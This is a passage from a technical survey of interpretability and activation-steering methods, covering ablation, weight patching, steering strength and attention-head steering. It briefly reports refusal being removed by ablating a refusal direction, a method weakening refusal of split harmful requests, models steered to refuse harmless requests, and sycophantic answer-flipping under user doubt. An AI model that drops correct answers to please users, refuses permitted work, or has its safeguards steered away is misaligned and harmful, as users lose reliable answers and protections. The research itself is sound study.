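When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with their averages, the logit difference was still 87 per cent of its original value, so the circuit is close to sufficient for these sentences. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The circuit failed the hardest version of this test, so the remaining heads evidently have some role in the full model.

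### Self-repair

The researchers found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only about 5 per cent because other heads increased their contributions to the correct name, an effect called self-repair.

Self-repair makes the effect of an ablation smaller than the component's normal contribution. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to a logit difference of 4.0. When we ablate them, the backup heads add 2.8 more than before, so the difference falls only to 3.8. The measured effect is 0.2, although the name movers normally supply three quarters of the difference.

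Holding all later components at their outputs from the original run stops them from compensating and recovers the figure of 3.0. Both figures are correct. The 3.0 is the name movers' direct contribution in normal operation, and the 0.2 is the effect a developer should expect from deleting them.

Normalisation can cause some compensation even without backup heads. Removing an output that made the stream vector longer leaves a shorter vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains.

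Researchers looking for a circuit therefore have to keep searching after they find the first components that matter. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by repeating their path-patching experiment with the name movers removed. Kadem and Zheng argue that when components interact like this, a component's importance depends on which others are present.

### Interchange-Sobol: swapping against deleting

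The difference between zero and swapped values can also be informative in itself. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, used it to separate the content a component carries from the component's general importance. Their method, Interchange-Sobol, applies both interventions to the same attention or feed-forward output. With Y for the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, it computes

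S_swap = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / ( 2 Var(Y) )

S_zero = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / ( 2 Var(Y) )

δ = S_swap − S_zero

A positive δ means the wrong content does more damage than no content. Suppose a component adds +1 to Y on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Zeroing it always changes Y by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Swapping in its output from a random prompt changes Y by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2. For a component that always adds 3, the average squared change is 9 with zeroing and 0 with swapping.

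Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on factual recall, indirect objects and repeated sequences, with 500 pairs of prompts per task. They intervened only at the last token and took each replacement activation from a prompt with a similar logit difference and similar contributions from each layer.

For factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward layer had the highest S_swap of the 24 attention and feed-forward layers. It ranked 9th under zero ablation, and 11th and 13th under two other standard methods. Its δ was 0.103, and its S_swap was 2.31 times its S_zero. For example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but inserting this layer's output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th in the model's predictions.

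Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common, using 141 pairs of each kind. In the first feed-forward layer, S_swap was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as "is a citizen of". In the attention layer of block 9, sharing a subject reduced S_swap from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing a relation made little difference. They conclude that the early layer carries the relation and the later one retrieves information about the subject.

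"Relation" may be too strong a word for what the early layer carries. The two prompts in the Yahoo example end in "by" and "in", and the last word is available at its own position before any attention, so swapping this layer's output could have much the same effect as changing that word. Comparing prompts that express different relations but end in the same word would test this.

The ratio of 2.31 also does not fit the simplest account of the method, in which a component's contribution just adds to Y, as in the examples above. Swapping could then produce at most twice the squared change of zeroing. The excess could be noise or come from non-linear effects in later layers. Holding late attention and feed-forward outputs at their original values removed 82 per cent of the squared change that the swap had caused, which is independent evidence that later layers matter.

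The roles also depended on the task. On the indirect-object task, δ was negative for the first feed-forward layer and highest for attention in blocks 9 and 10, which contain the name-mover heads. In Qwen, the leading component for factual recall was the first attention layer, not the first feed-forward layer.

Guo and colleagues kept two of GPT-2 small's 24 layers for factual recall and set the other 22 to zero. Accuracy was 70.0 per cent when they kept the two layers ranked highest by S_swap, and 57.4 per cent when they kept the two ranked highest by zero ablation. The results cover only single-token answers.

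### Weight patching: looking for the source in the parameters

Patching activations can identify a component that merely passes on what earlier components computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for the source of the computation by replacing parameters instead. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, then run the patched model on the same prompt.

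They measure the result against a vector v in the residual stream, obtained by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without an instruction. Let F be the similarity between the stream and v at a chosen layer. The score for component c has the same form as the recovered share:

E(c) = average of ( F_base with tuned c − F_base ) / ( F_tuned − F_base )

The main experiments used three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The six tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or without commas. Sun and colleagues left out the other IFEval tasks because the vectors for those tasks were too weak to test reliably.

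Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching from the tuned model into the base model. On the capital-letters task in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching mostly identified heads in middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the highest-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little. Ablating the neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered more. The researchers infer that early neurons are a likely source of the behaviour, and that the heads gather and route the signal.

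The design of the two tests explains part of this contrast. An activation taken from a middle layer of the tuned model reflects every tuned weight before it. In weight patching, all weights except the patched ones come from the base model, so a later component whose new weights depend on signals from other tuned components will show little effect. Early neurons receive similar inputs in both models, so this problem affects them less.

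Sun and colleagues also traced backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them, and compared these neurons with those found by weight patching. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap over the six tasks averaged 54 per cent for the best-matching head and 35 per cent for all 20 heads. Some overlap was to be expected, because both rankings depend on the same weight changes.

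Exact weight patching is slow for neurons, so the researchers also tested a gradient estimate, which multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's gradient. The table shows the time each method took and the share of the top 1,000 neurons on which the methods agreed.

| Model | Exact | Gradient estimate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
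| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The estimate is less reliable in the larger models, where it saves the most time. Sun and colleagues use it to select candidates, which they then test exactly.

Weight patching needs two models with the same architecture, and it can locate only what changed between them. If the base model could already recognise an instruction and tuning only connected that ability to the output, the method would find the new connection but miss the neurons that recognise the instruction.

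## Steering the residual stream: which point in the block and which layer

Once causal tests have shown that a model uses a direction in its activations, a developer can try to change the model's behaviour by shifting the activations along that direction. This usually means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, at a strength that can vary between requests.

The standard way to obtain the steering vector is difference of means. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses a typical version of this method.

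1. Generate 500 texts that express the target concept, such as joy, and 500 that don't. The second set can express the opposite concept or come from an empty prompt.
2. Run the model on every text, record the residual stream at one layer, and average it over the tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. On a new prompt, add a multiple of the result at the same layer: h ← h + αv.

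The number α is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector at every position of the prompt, while others add it only at the last position. If the activations for joyful texts average (3, 1) and those for the other texts average (1, 1), v is the difference, (2, 0), and a strength of 1.5 moves a residual stream of (0, 2) to (3, 2).

The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the joyful texts also have more exclamation marks, adding v may make the model produce them.

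### Before the feed-forward layer, after it, or after the block

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared points in the block by asking where steering can best imitate fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. They analysed the gated feed-forward layer, here in matrix form:

n = g( m W_gate ) ⊙ ( m W_in )

FeedForward(m) = n W_out

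Here n contains the neurons' activations, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adding a small vector s to the input m changes the output by approximately

[ g′(m W_gate) ⊙ (m W_in) ⊙ (s W_gate) + g(m W_gate) ⊙ (s W_in) ] W_out

where g′ is the slope of g. Small changes to the three weight matrices, written with a Δ, change the output by approximately

[ g′(m W_gate) ⊙ (m W_in) ⊙ (m ΔW_gate) + g(m W_gate) ⊙ (m ΔW_in) ] W_out + n ΔW_out

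The brackets have the same form, but steering the input has no counterpart to the last term, n ΔW_out, which changes what each neuron adds to the stream. Steering the input changes only how active the neurons are. The single neuron in the earlier two-dimensional example adds (½, −1) per unit of activation, so the layer's output remains a multiple of (½, −1) whatever we add to its input. Fine-tuning could make the neuron add (1, 1) instead, and a vector added after the layer could produce the same change.

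Even the brackets usually can't match exactly, because the vector s has only one entry per dimension of the stream but would have to satisfy two equations for every neuron. The comparison also covers only the feed-forward layer's own output. When a developer edits the mid-block stream, s also reaches the block output through the residual connection.

Adila and colleagues then argue for steering after the whole block. On Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the magnitude of a Llama model's feed-forward output was only 40 to 70 per cent of the block output's. They conclude that steering the feed-forward output misses part of what fine-tuning changes.

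For a fixed vector, however, the two points are equivalent in the standard block:

m + ( FeedForward(m) + s ) = ( m + FeedForward(m) ) + s

The choice matters when s depends on the activation at the site. Adila and colleagues use such a method, a small trained network called an adapter:

h ← h + φ( h W₁ ) W₂

The function φ can be non-linear or leave its input unchanged. An adapter placed after the feed-forward layer receives only that layer's output, while one placed after the block receives the whole stream, including what attention added. The 40 to 70 per cent figure compares the sizes of these two inputs, not how much of fine-tuning's effect an adapter at either point could reproduce.

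Adila and colleagues put an adapter after every block and trained about 0.04 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Average accuracy over six benchmarks differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter finished 0.2 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, finished 2.2 points below, with eleven times as many trained parameters as the adapter. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA did better than the adapter, finishing 0.8 points above full fine-tuning while the adapter finished 0.9 below.

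These results do not show that the choice of site caused the improvement. ReFT, an earlier method, also edits the residual stream, and Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer with the same number of parameters. It scored 6.5 points below full fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, so the adapter's advantage over ReFT probably comes from its form or training. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their gains combine the effects of the site and of steering every layer.

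They also trained a version with a single fixed vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering. It beat LoFiT, a method that edits chosen attention heads, by 4.7 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 7.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. LoFiT was ahead by 0.2 points on Gemma-3-1B and 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B. In some other studies, intervening on heads also worked better than intervening on the residual stream.

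In less rigorous experiments from the same project, Adila found that models differ in how they respond to steering before the feed-forward layer. She replaced the activation there with the one from a fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and measured whether the output moved towards the fine-tuned model's output. It did at many layers of Llama, but in Gemma the replacement had almost no effect after the first layer. Steering after the feed-forward layer did work in Gemma, which suggests that something inside that layer blocks the signal. The cause remains unknown. Adila first suspected Gemma's activation function, but the factors that multiply s in the first-order formula had similar sizes in both models.

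### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

By convention, developers often steer at the middle layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measurement to replace this habit, the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main component is the accuracy of the logit lens:

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ top token of Norm(hᵢ) W_U is tᵢ ]

Here hᵢ is the stream at layer ℓ for prompt i, tᵢ is the correct next token, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a second accuracy, A_mlp, a small trained network corrects the stream vector before the output matrix is applied. The profile at a layer consists of A_lin, the gap A_mlp − A_lin, and a sensitivity λ, which measures how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change.

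The two accuracies define three regimes.

| A_mlp | A_lin | State of the concept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Not yet in the stream | No steering method works |
| High | Low | Present, but not in a form the output matrix can read | Difference of means fails, non-linear methods might work |
| High | High | Aligned with the output | Difference of means works |

Billa tested the measure on 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, he compared the highest A_lin at any layer with the largest increase in the target word's probability from steering. The rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across the models.

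Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among pairs with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The prediction failed for the pair "even" and "odd" in Gemma, where A_lin reached 0.27 but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the output matrix, thousands of other tokens ranked above the target.

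Steering at the middle layer worked poorly on factual tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at layer 13 had almost no effect on any of five tasks, which included arithmetic, capitals and completing sequences. A_lin was zero at that layer, although A_mlp showed that the information was already present in several of these tasks. Billa also tried to make the model answer "Paris" where the correct answer was London. Steering at layer 13 did not change the completions, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, showed the same pattern, with no effect at layer 8 and a clear one at layer 13.

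A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer. A logistic regression probe classified the examples with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma. But in the sequence task, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

But always steering at Gemma's second-to-last layer worked nearly as well as using the profile to choose a layer. This simpler rule matched the profile's choice on three of the five tasks. On the other two, it raised the target's probability by 0.120 and 0.066, compared with 0.130 and 0.084 for the profile. Using the profile also required excluding the last layer, which it would otherwise have selected for geography even though steering there had almost no effect. The profile's main advantage is that it can predict which concepts are worth trying to steer.

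Both the measure and the tests cover only single-token answers, which may favour late layers. Refusing a harmful request takes whole sentences, and in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing the refusal direction worked throughout the second half of the model, including the middle layer. Billa explains this by how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at that layer. But this separation is a different measure from A_lin, and the probe results show that good separation does not guarantee successful steering.

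### What an added vector does downstream

The best layer to steer can be different for longer answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, using reinforcement learning instead of difference of means. In each run they trained one vector at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 27.

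| Vector added at | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No layer | 14.3% |
| Layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Layer 27, the last | 29.4% |
| Every layer | 42.9% |
| No layer, full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

The model chose its words with some randomness in all these tests. Without a vector, always choosing the most likely word raised accuracy from 14.3 to 24.8 per cent, so part of each gain may come from less random word choices.

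The best single layers were near the middle, unlike in Billa's factual tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best was layer 9 of 32. Steering at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen worked far worse than at neighbouring layers, and Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that steering won't work at nearby layers.

A vector s added at the last layer can act only through the output matrix. Ignoring normalisation, it changes the logits by s W_U, the same amount for every prompt. In Qwen, the vector boosted the word "To" most and had its largest effect on the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead of steering recovered about three quarters of the gain.

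At the second-to-last layer, the vector still passes through one block. It could change the queries and keys, and so where the heads attend, but in Qwen this had little effect. What mattered in attention was the value path of a single head. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, a vector added at every position has the same effect whatever the head attends to:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ( xⱼ + s ) W_OV = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV + s W_OV

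The head adds the constant s W_OV, and the feed-forward layer responds to it. Adding the vector after attention instead preserved more than half of the gain, which suggests that the vector acts mainly through the feed-forward layer. The vector for Llama also kept about 70 per cent of its gain when it bypassed attention, but no single head accounted for the remaining gain.

A vector added at an early layer passes through many blocks, which change its direction. Sinii and colleagues measured the resulting shift in the stream for each token and compared it with the average shift at the same layer. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection and stayed above 0.3 in all later layers. The shifts therefore kept a common direction across tokens, but this direction was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those later layers. Because later blocks do not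 simply turn an early vector into one that works at their layer, a vector obtained at layer 5 may not work at layer 20. Difference-of-means vectors may change differently as they pass through the blocks.

The vectors often transferred between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse, so a developer who updates a model has to test its steering vectors again.

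Experiments in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) suggest another reason why a measure based on the next token can miss useful steering vectors. After removing the output direction of the token the model was about to predict, Guda disturbed the directions along which prompts differ most, and the text changed almost immediately. Disturbing the directions with the next-highest variation changed the text only several tokens later. Most of the remaining directions had little direct connection to the next token, but the model still needed them to generate text.

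### How much to add

Each later layer normalises its input, so the effect of a vector depends on its length relative to the stream's. Suppose we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream. After normalisation to length 1, the component along the added vector is

10 / √( ‖h‖² + 10² )

This is 0.45 if the stream has length 20, but only 0.10 if it has length 100. Comparing two layers with a vector of the same length can therefore make one layer look better just because its stream is shorter. A fairer comparison keeps the ratio ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖ constant, which means setting

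α = c ‖h‖ / ‖v‖

with the same c at each layer and a typical value for ‖h‖. Guda's experiments on 18 models also support thinking in these terms, because the stream's direction affected behaviour more than its length did.

Difference-of-means vectors vary in length too, so the same α can add a much larger vector for one concept than for another. In Billa's tests on Gemma-2-2B, the vectors ranged in length from 2.4 to 149. Longer vectors also tended to cause larger changes in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

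Very large doses make the output independent of the prompt. After steering at one layer, the final logits are

logits(α) = Norm( h + αv + R(α) ) W_U

where R(α) is the total change in what later layers add. Because those layers normalise their inputs, R(α) stays bounded as α grows, and αv eventually outweighs everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the logits then approach Norm(v) W_U, which contains no trace of the prompt.

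Suppose two prompts have streams (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. Adding 100 times the steering vector (1, 0) gives (103, 4) and (96, 3). Scaling these to length 1 gives about (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.03), so the output matrix receives nearly the same vector for both prompts. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models towards joy with α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In Billa's refusal experiment, subtracting half the steering vector removed the refusals, but when two or more times the vector was subtracted, the answers degenerated into repetition.

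Small doses cost much less. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the damage as the increase in the model's cross-entropy when it predicts ordinary text. Near zero, the increase is approximately proportional to α²:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ cα²

Here c is a constant that depends on the model and the vector. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The proof assumes a simplified model in which each word belongs to exactly one concept, but tests on real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero. At high doses, the damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

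The presence of the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, but in some cases it dipped because a punctuation mark became the most likely token. The probability of an individual word often rises and then falls, as a few other words take over at higher doses.

These curves suggest a search in two steps. The developer first finds the largest strength at which the output doesn't visibly break down, then looks below it for the strength at which the output expresses the concept most while the rise in cross-entropy stays within a chosen limit. The best strength varies between prompts, so a fixed strength won't be the best for every prompt.

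### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same behaviour by asking for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored highest and fine-tuning came second. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for how well an answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and whether it still follows the user's instruction, so an answer that fails completely on one of these gets zero overall.

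Later steering methods narrowed the gap with prompting, and on some tasks outperformed it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores 75 to 151 per cent higher than difference of means on AxBench, though prompting still scored highest. In all three models tested, the new method beat prompting on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on benchmarks for personality and emotion. Prompting may have an advantage on AxBench because topics are easy to request in words.

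Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited the poor results for sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and describe the features, steering with those features came close to LoRA on AxBench. The original comparison may therefore have understated what sparse autoencoders could do, but this version loses the advantage of not needing labelled examples.

Prompting may work better than steering partly because a prompt affects some tokens more than others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, recorded the activations for the same answer with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one from the other. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens of the answer and close to zero at others.

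They therefore trained a vector z whose strength depends on the activation at each token:

h ← h + α ReLU( h · w + b ) z

The probe, with weights w and offset b, determines how strongly to steer, and the ReLU makes that strength zero when the probe's output is negative. If α = 1 and h · w + b is 2 at one token and −1 at another, the method adds 2z at the first and nothing at the second. In one version, Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and z to make the steered activations match those produced by the prompt. They could also leave out training examples in which the prompt had failed, which gave the method a chance to outperform the prompt.

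This approach compared favourably with prompting on a test of adopting personas and on AxBench, where the covariance method, a different technique, lost to prompting. Prompting remained ahead of this approach on IFEval, where the instructions demand specific formats. Many such rules are hard to express as a push along one direction, because the right action depends on what the model has already written. For example, an answer limited to three paragraphs needs a push to stop after the third paragraph but not after the first.

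## Intervening on attention: chosen heads, scores and cached values

In several studies, steering attention heads worked better than steering the residual stream. Most of these methods add a vector to the outputs of chosen heads, which leaves those heads' attention weights unchanged. Other methods change the attention weights, or the keys and values that the heads use.

### Inference-time intervention

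Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 to make a model's answers more truthful. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, describe the method in these steps:

1. Join each prompt to an answer that shows the desired behaviour or to one that doesn't, run the model, and record every head's output at the last token.
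2. Train a separate linear probe on each head with four fifths of the examples, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. During generation, add a difference-of-means vector to the output of each of these heads.

Let oₕ be the weighted average of values that head h computes, before its output projection. The edit is

oₕ ← oₕ + α σₕ uₕ

where uₕ is the steering direction with length 1, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the strength. A head whose output varies little therefore gets a small push.

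In the standard block, adding fixed vectors to the heads is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the stream, as is adding a fixed vector to the feed-forward output. If sₕ is the vector added to head h, adding Σₕ sₕ W_Oʰ to the mid-block stream gives exactly the same output. So if steering heads works better than steering the stream, the reason must be the vectors and layers that the method selects. The two edits differ in Gemma 3, which normalises the attention output before adding it to the stream.

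### The sycophancy comparison

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared sites on one form of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, then answered again after the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that were wrong the second time.

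Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6 per cent in the residual stream and 97.3 per cent in the feed-forward layers. Probes were accurate on only a few attention heads, mainly in the middle layers. They then steered the model away from sycophancy at each site, using the probe's weights as the direction.

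| Intervention | Flips, Gemma | Flips, Llama | Second answers correct, Gemma | Second answers correct, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, feed-forward | 42.6% | 44.7% | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% |
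| Probe direction, feed-forward | 43.9% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 39.0% |

Steering the heads gave the lowest flip rate in both models. But in Llama, steering along random directions also reduced the flip rate by 7 to 9 points, and steering along the probe directions in the feed-forward layers and the residual stream did no better. So about a third of the 26.7-point drop from steering Llama's heads could come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

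The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, steering the heads changed Gemma's flips from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama's fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. Assuming the same size, Gemma gave 18 more correct second answers with steering, but 10 of these followed a wrong first answer. Gemma's vector therefore seems to have done more than make the model keep its first answers. Llama's whole gain came from correct answers that it kept.

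Genadi and colleagues did not search the sites equally. For the heads, they tried a grid of strengths and numbers of heads, but for the other sites they mostly varied the strength at single layers. They also steered several feed-forward layers of Llama at once, but kept the strength per layer the same, so four layers received about four times the total push. Second-answer accuracy fell from 41.5 per cent with one layer to 36.0 per cent with four. The main comparison reports only 39.8 per cent for feed-forward steering, so it did not use the best feed-forward setting on this measure.

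The probes may also have learned to detect the wording of the replies rather than sycophancy itself. In the example dialogues, the sycophantic reply opens by telling the user that they are right to question the model, while the firm one opens with "I understand your doubt". A probe could score well by detecting such phrases, but its direction would then be poorly suited to changing whether the model keeps its answer. This could partly explain why steering is weak even though the probes are nearly perfect.

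Genadi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where the heads attend. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. The researchers suggest that steering reduces attention to the objection. But steering adds the vector after the head has computed its attention weights, so it cannot change those weights at that token. It could change attention only in later layers, or at later tokens once the generated text differs.

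Steering the heads also reduced flips on two other question sets. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's rate fell by 5.1 points on MMLU, where the system prompt did slightly better, and by 6.7 points on ARC. These results cover one behaviour in two models with at most 4 billion parameters. They are good evidence that this selection of heads works in Llama, but they don't establish that heads are a better place to intervene than the residual stream.

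### Choosing heads by their causal effect

A head can have an accurate probe without influencing the answer. In Generative Causal Mediation, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead rank heads by their effect on whole answers. They take two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as an instruction to respond in prose or in verse, and record the model's answer to each. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output patched in from the verse run:

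effect(h) = log P( verse answer | prose prompt, h patched ) − log P( prose answer | prose prompt, h patched )

The model only has to score two existing answers, so ranking the heads requires neither new text nor a judge.

The researchers tested the method on three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were to refuse harmless requests, to criticise a poem that the user loves, and to answer in verse. They counted steering as successful if a judge model gave the answer full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows their results averaged over models and tasks, with a row for each way of steering the chosen heads.

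| Steering method | Heads chosen by causal effect | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add difference of means | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replace output with a scaled average | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT, a trained edit | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Most of the advantage of causal selection comes from difference-of-means steering. With the second method, probe selection sometimes did much better than causal selection, for example 0.45 against 0.20 for verse in Qwen. Each figure is an average over 120 settings of strength and number of heads, so it measures how often a setting works rather than how well the best one does. One in twelve of these settings steers every head, so the selection method makes no difference there.

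Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads by the effect of setting their output to zero. Selecting heads this way scored 0.26, no better than selecting them at random. Steering requires heads that can push the model towards a different answer, but zeroing a head tests only whether the model needs it for its current answer. Self-repair can hide even that need.

Heads didn't always need to be chosen precisely. On the poem task, steering a random 3 per cent of heads succeeded every time on the prompts used to build the vectors. Adding an unscaled vector to every head often worked about as well as steering a selected few, although it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. Steering the smallest sets of heads tended to reduce MMLU scores most, while gently steering all heads reduced them only slightly, so editing fewer sites doesn't necessarily change the model less.

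The method also transferred unevenly to new prompts, with success rates of 10 to 30 per cent for reducing sycophancy and 40 to 80 per cent for inducing refusal. Every condition steered heads, so the study is useful for choosing which heads to steer, but it does not compare steering heads with steering the residual stream.

### The Stiefel comparison: strength can reverse the ranking

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces STARS, a method that steers for variety instead of a particular concept. It generates several answers in parallel and pushes their activations apart at every token, using vectors at right angles to one another. The Stiefel manifold is the set of all such groups of vectors. In one experiment, Gemma-1.1-2B wrote 20 test cases per program, and the researchers measured the share of each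 program's lines that the tests ran, since more varied tests should reach more lines.

| Site | Lines covered, strength 0.1 | Lines covered, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs, before the output projection | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Feed-forward output | 33.5% | 0.05% |

At a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice fairly random, whether intervening on the heads or the feed-forward output works better depends on the strength of the intervention. The results are almost equal when each site uses its better setting. At a temperature of 0.2, the heads led by 39.0 to 31.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues label the feed-forward row "residual stream", although they describe the site as the output of the feed-forward layer.

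They conclude that attention tolerates stronger interventions. However, STARS sets the length of its vectors relative to the activations at the chosen site, so the same strength can change the residual stream by different amounts at different sites. The vectors can also be much longer than the activations. If all 20 answers had the same activation, a strength of 0.5 would add vectors 3.2 times as long as that activation. With only two strengths tested, a lower or intermediate strength may work better for the feed-forward layers.

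The baseline is unreliable too. Without steering, the same model's coverage at a temperature of 1.0 is 0 per cent in this comparison but 5.36 per cent in the paper's main results.

### Adapting the attention matrices

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, change how heads match tokens as well as what they copy. They add a trained low-rank update to the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer:

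W ← W + λ A Bᵀ

Here A and B are narrow matrices, so the update has few parameters, and λ sets its strength. The new queries and keys change the score between positions i and j by

δᵢⱼ = ( qᵢ · Δkⱼ + Δqᵢ · kⱼ + Δqᵢ · Δkⱼ ) / √d_head

The changes Δqᵢ and Δkⱼ depend on the tokens at those positions, so the same update can redirect attention differently in different contexts. Jafari and colleagues trained one set of updates per model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts. The model receives the desired concept along with the instruction, so it doesn't need a new vector for each concept.

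On AxBench, which scores answers from 0 to 2, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested. The gain ranged from 0.06 in Qwen3-4B (1.53 to 1.59) to 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B (0.97 to 1.62). In five of the six models, MetaSteer followed the user's instruction less well than prompting but expressed the concept more strongly. It also sometimes weakened refusal when the researchers split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a risky concept.

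Jafari and colleagues argue for intervening on attention because changes there spread through all later computation. Testing this would require training the same kind of update on the feed-forward matrices, which their main experiments don't do. MetaSteer also changes weights, so its results may come more from training than from the choice of attention.

### How a steering vector shifts attention

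Steering the stream can redirect attention as a side effect. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, analyse a vector added to the normalised input of an attention layer. It shifts every query by some Δq and every key by some Δk, so the dot product becomes

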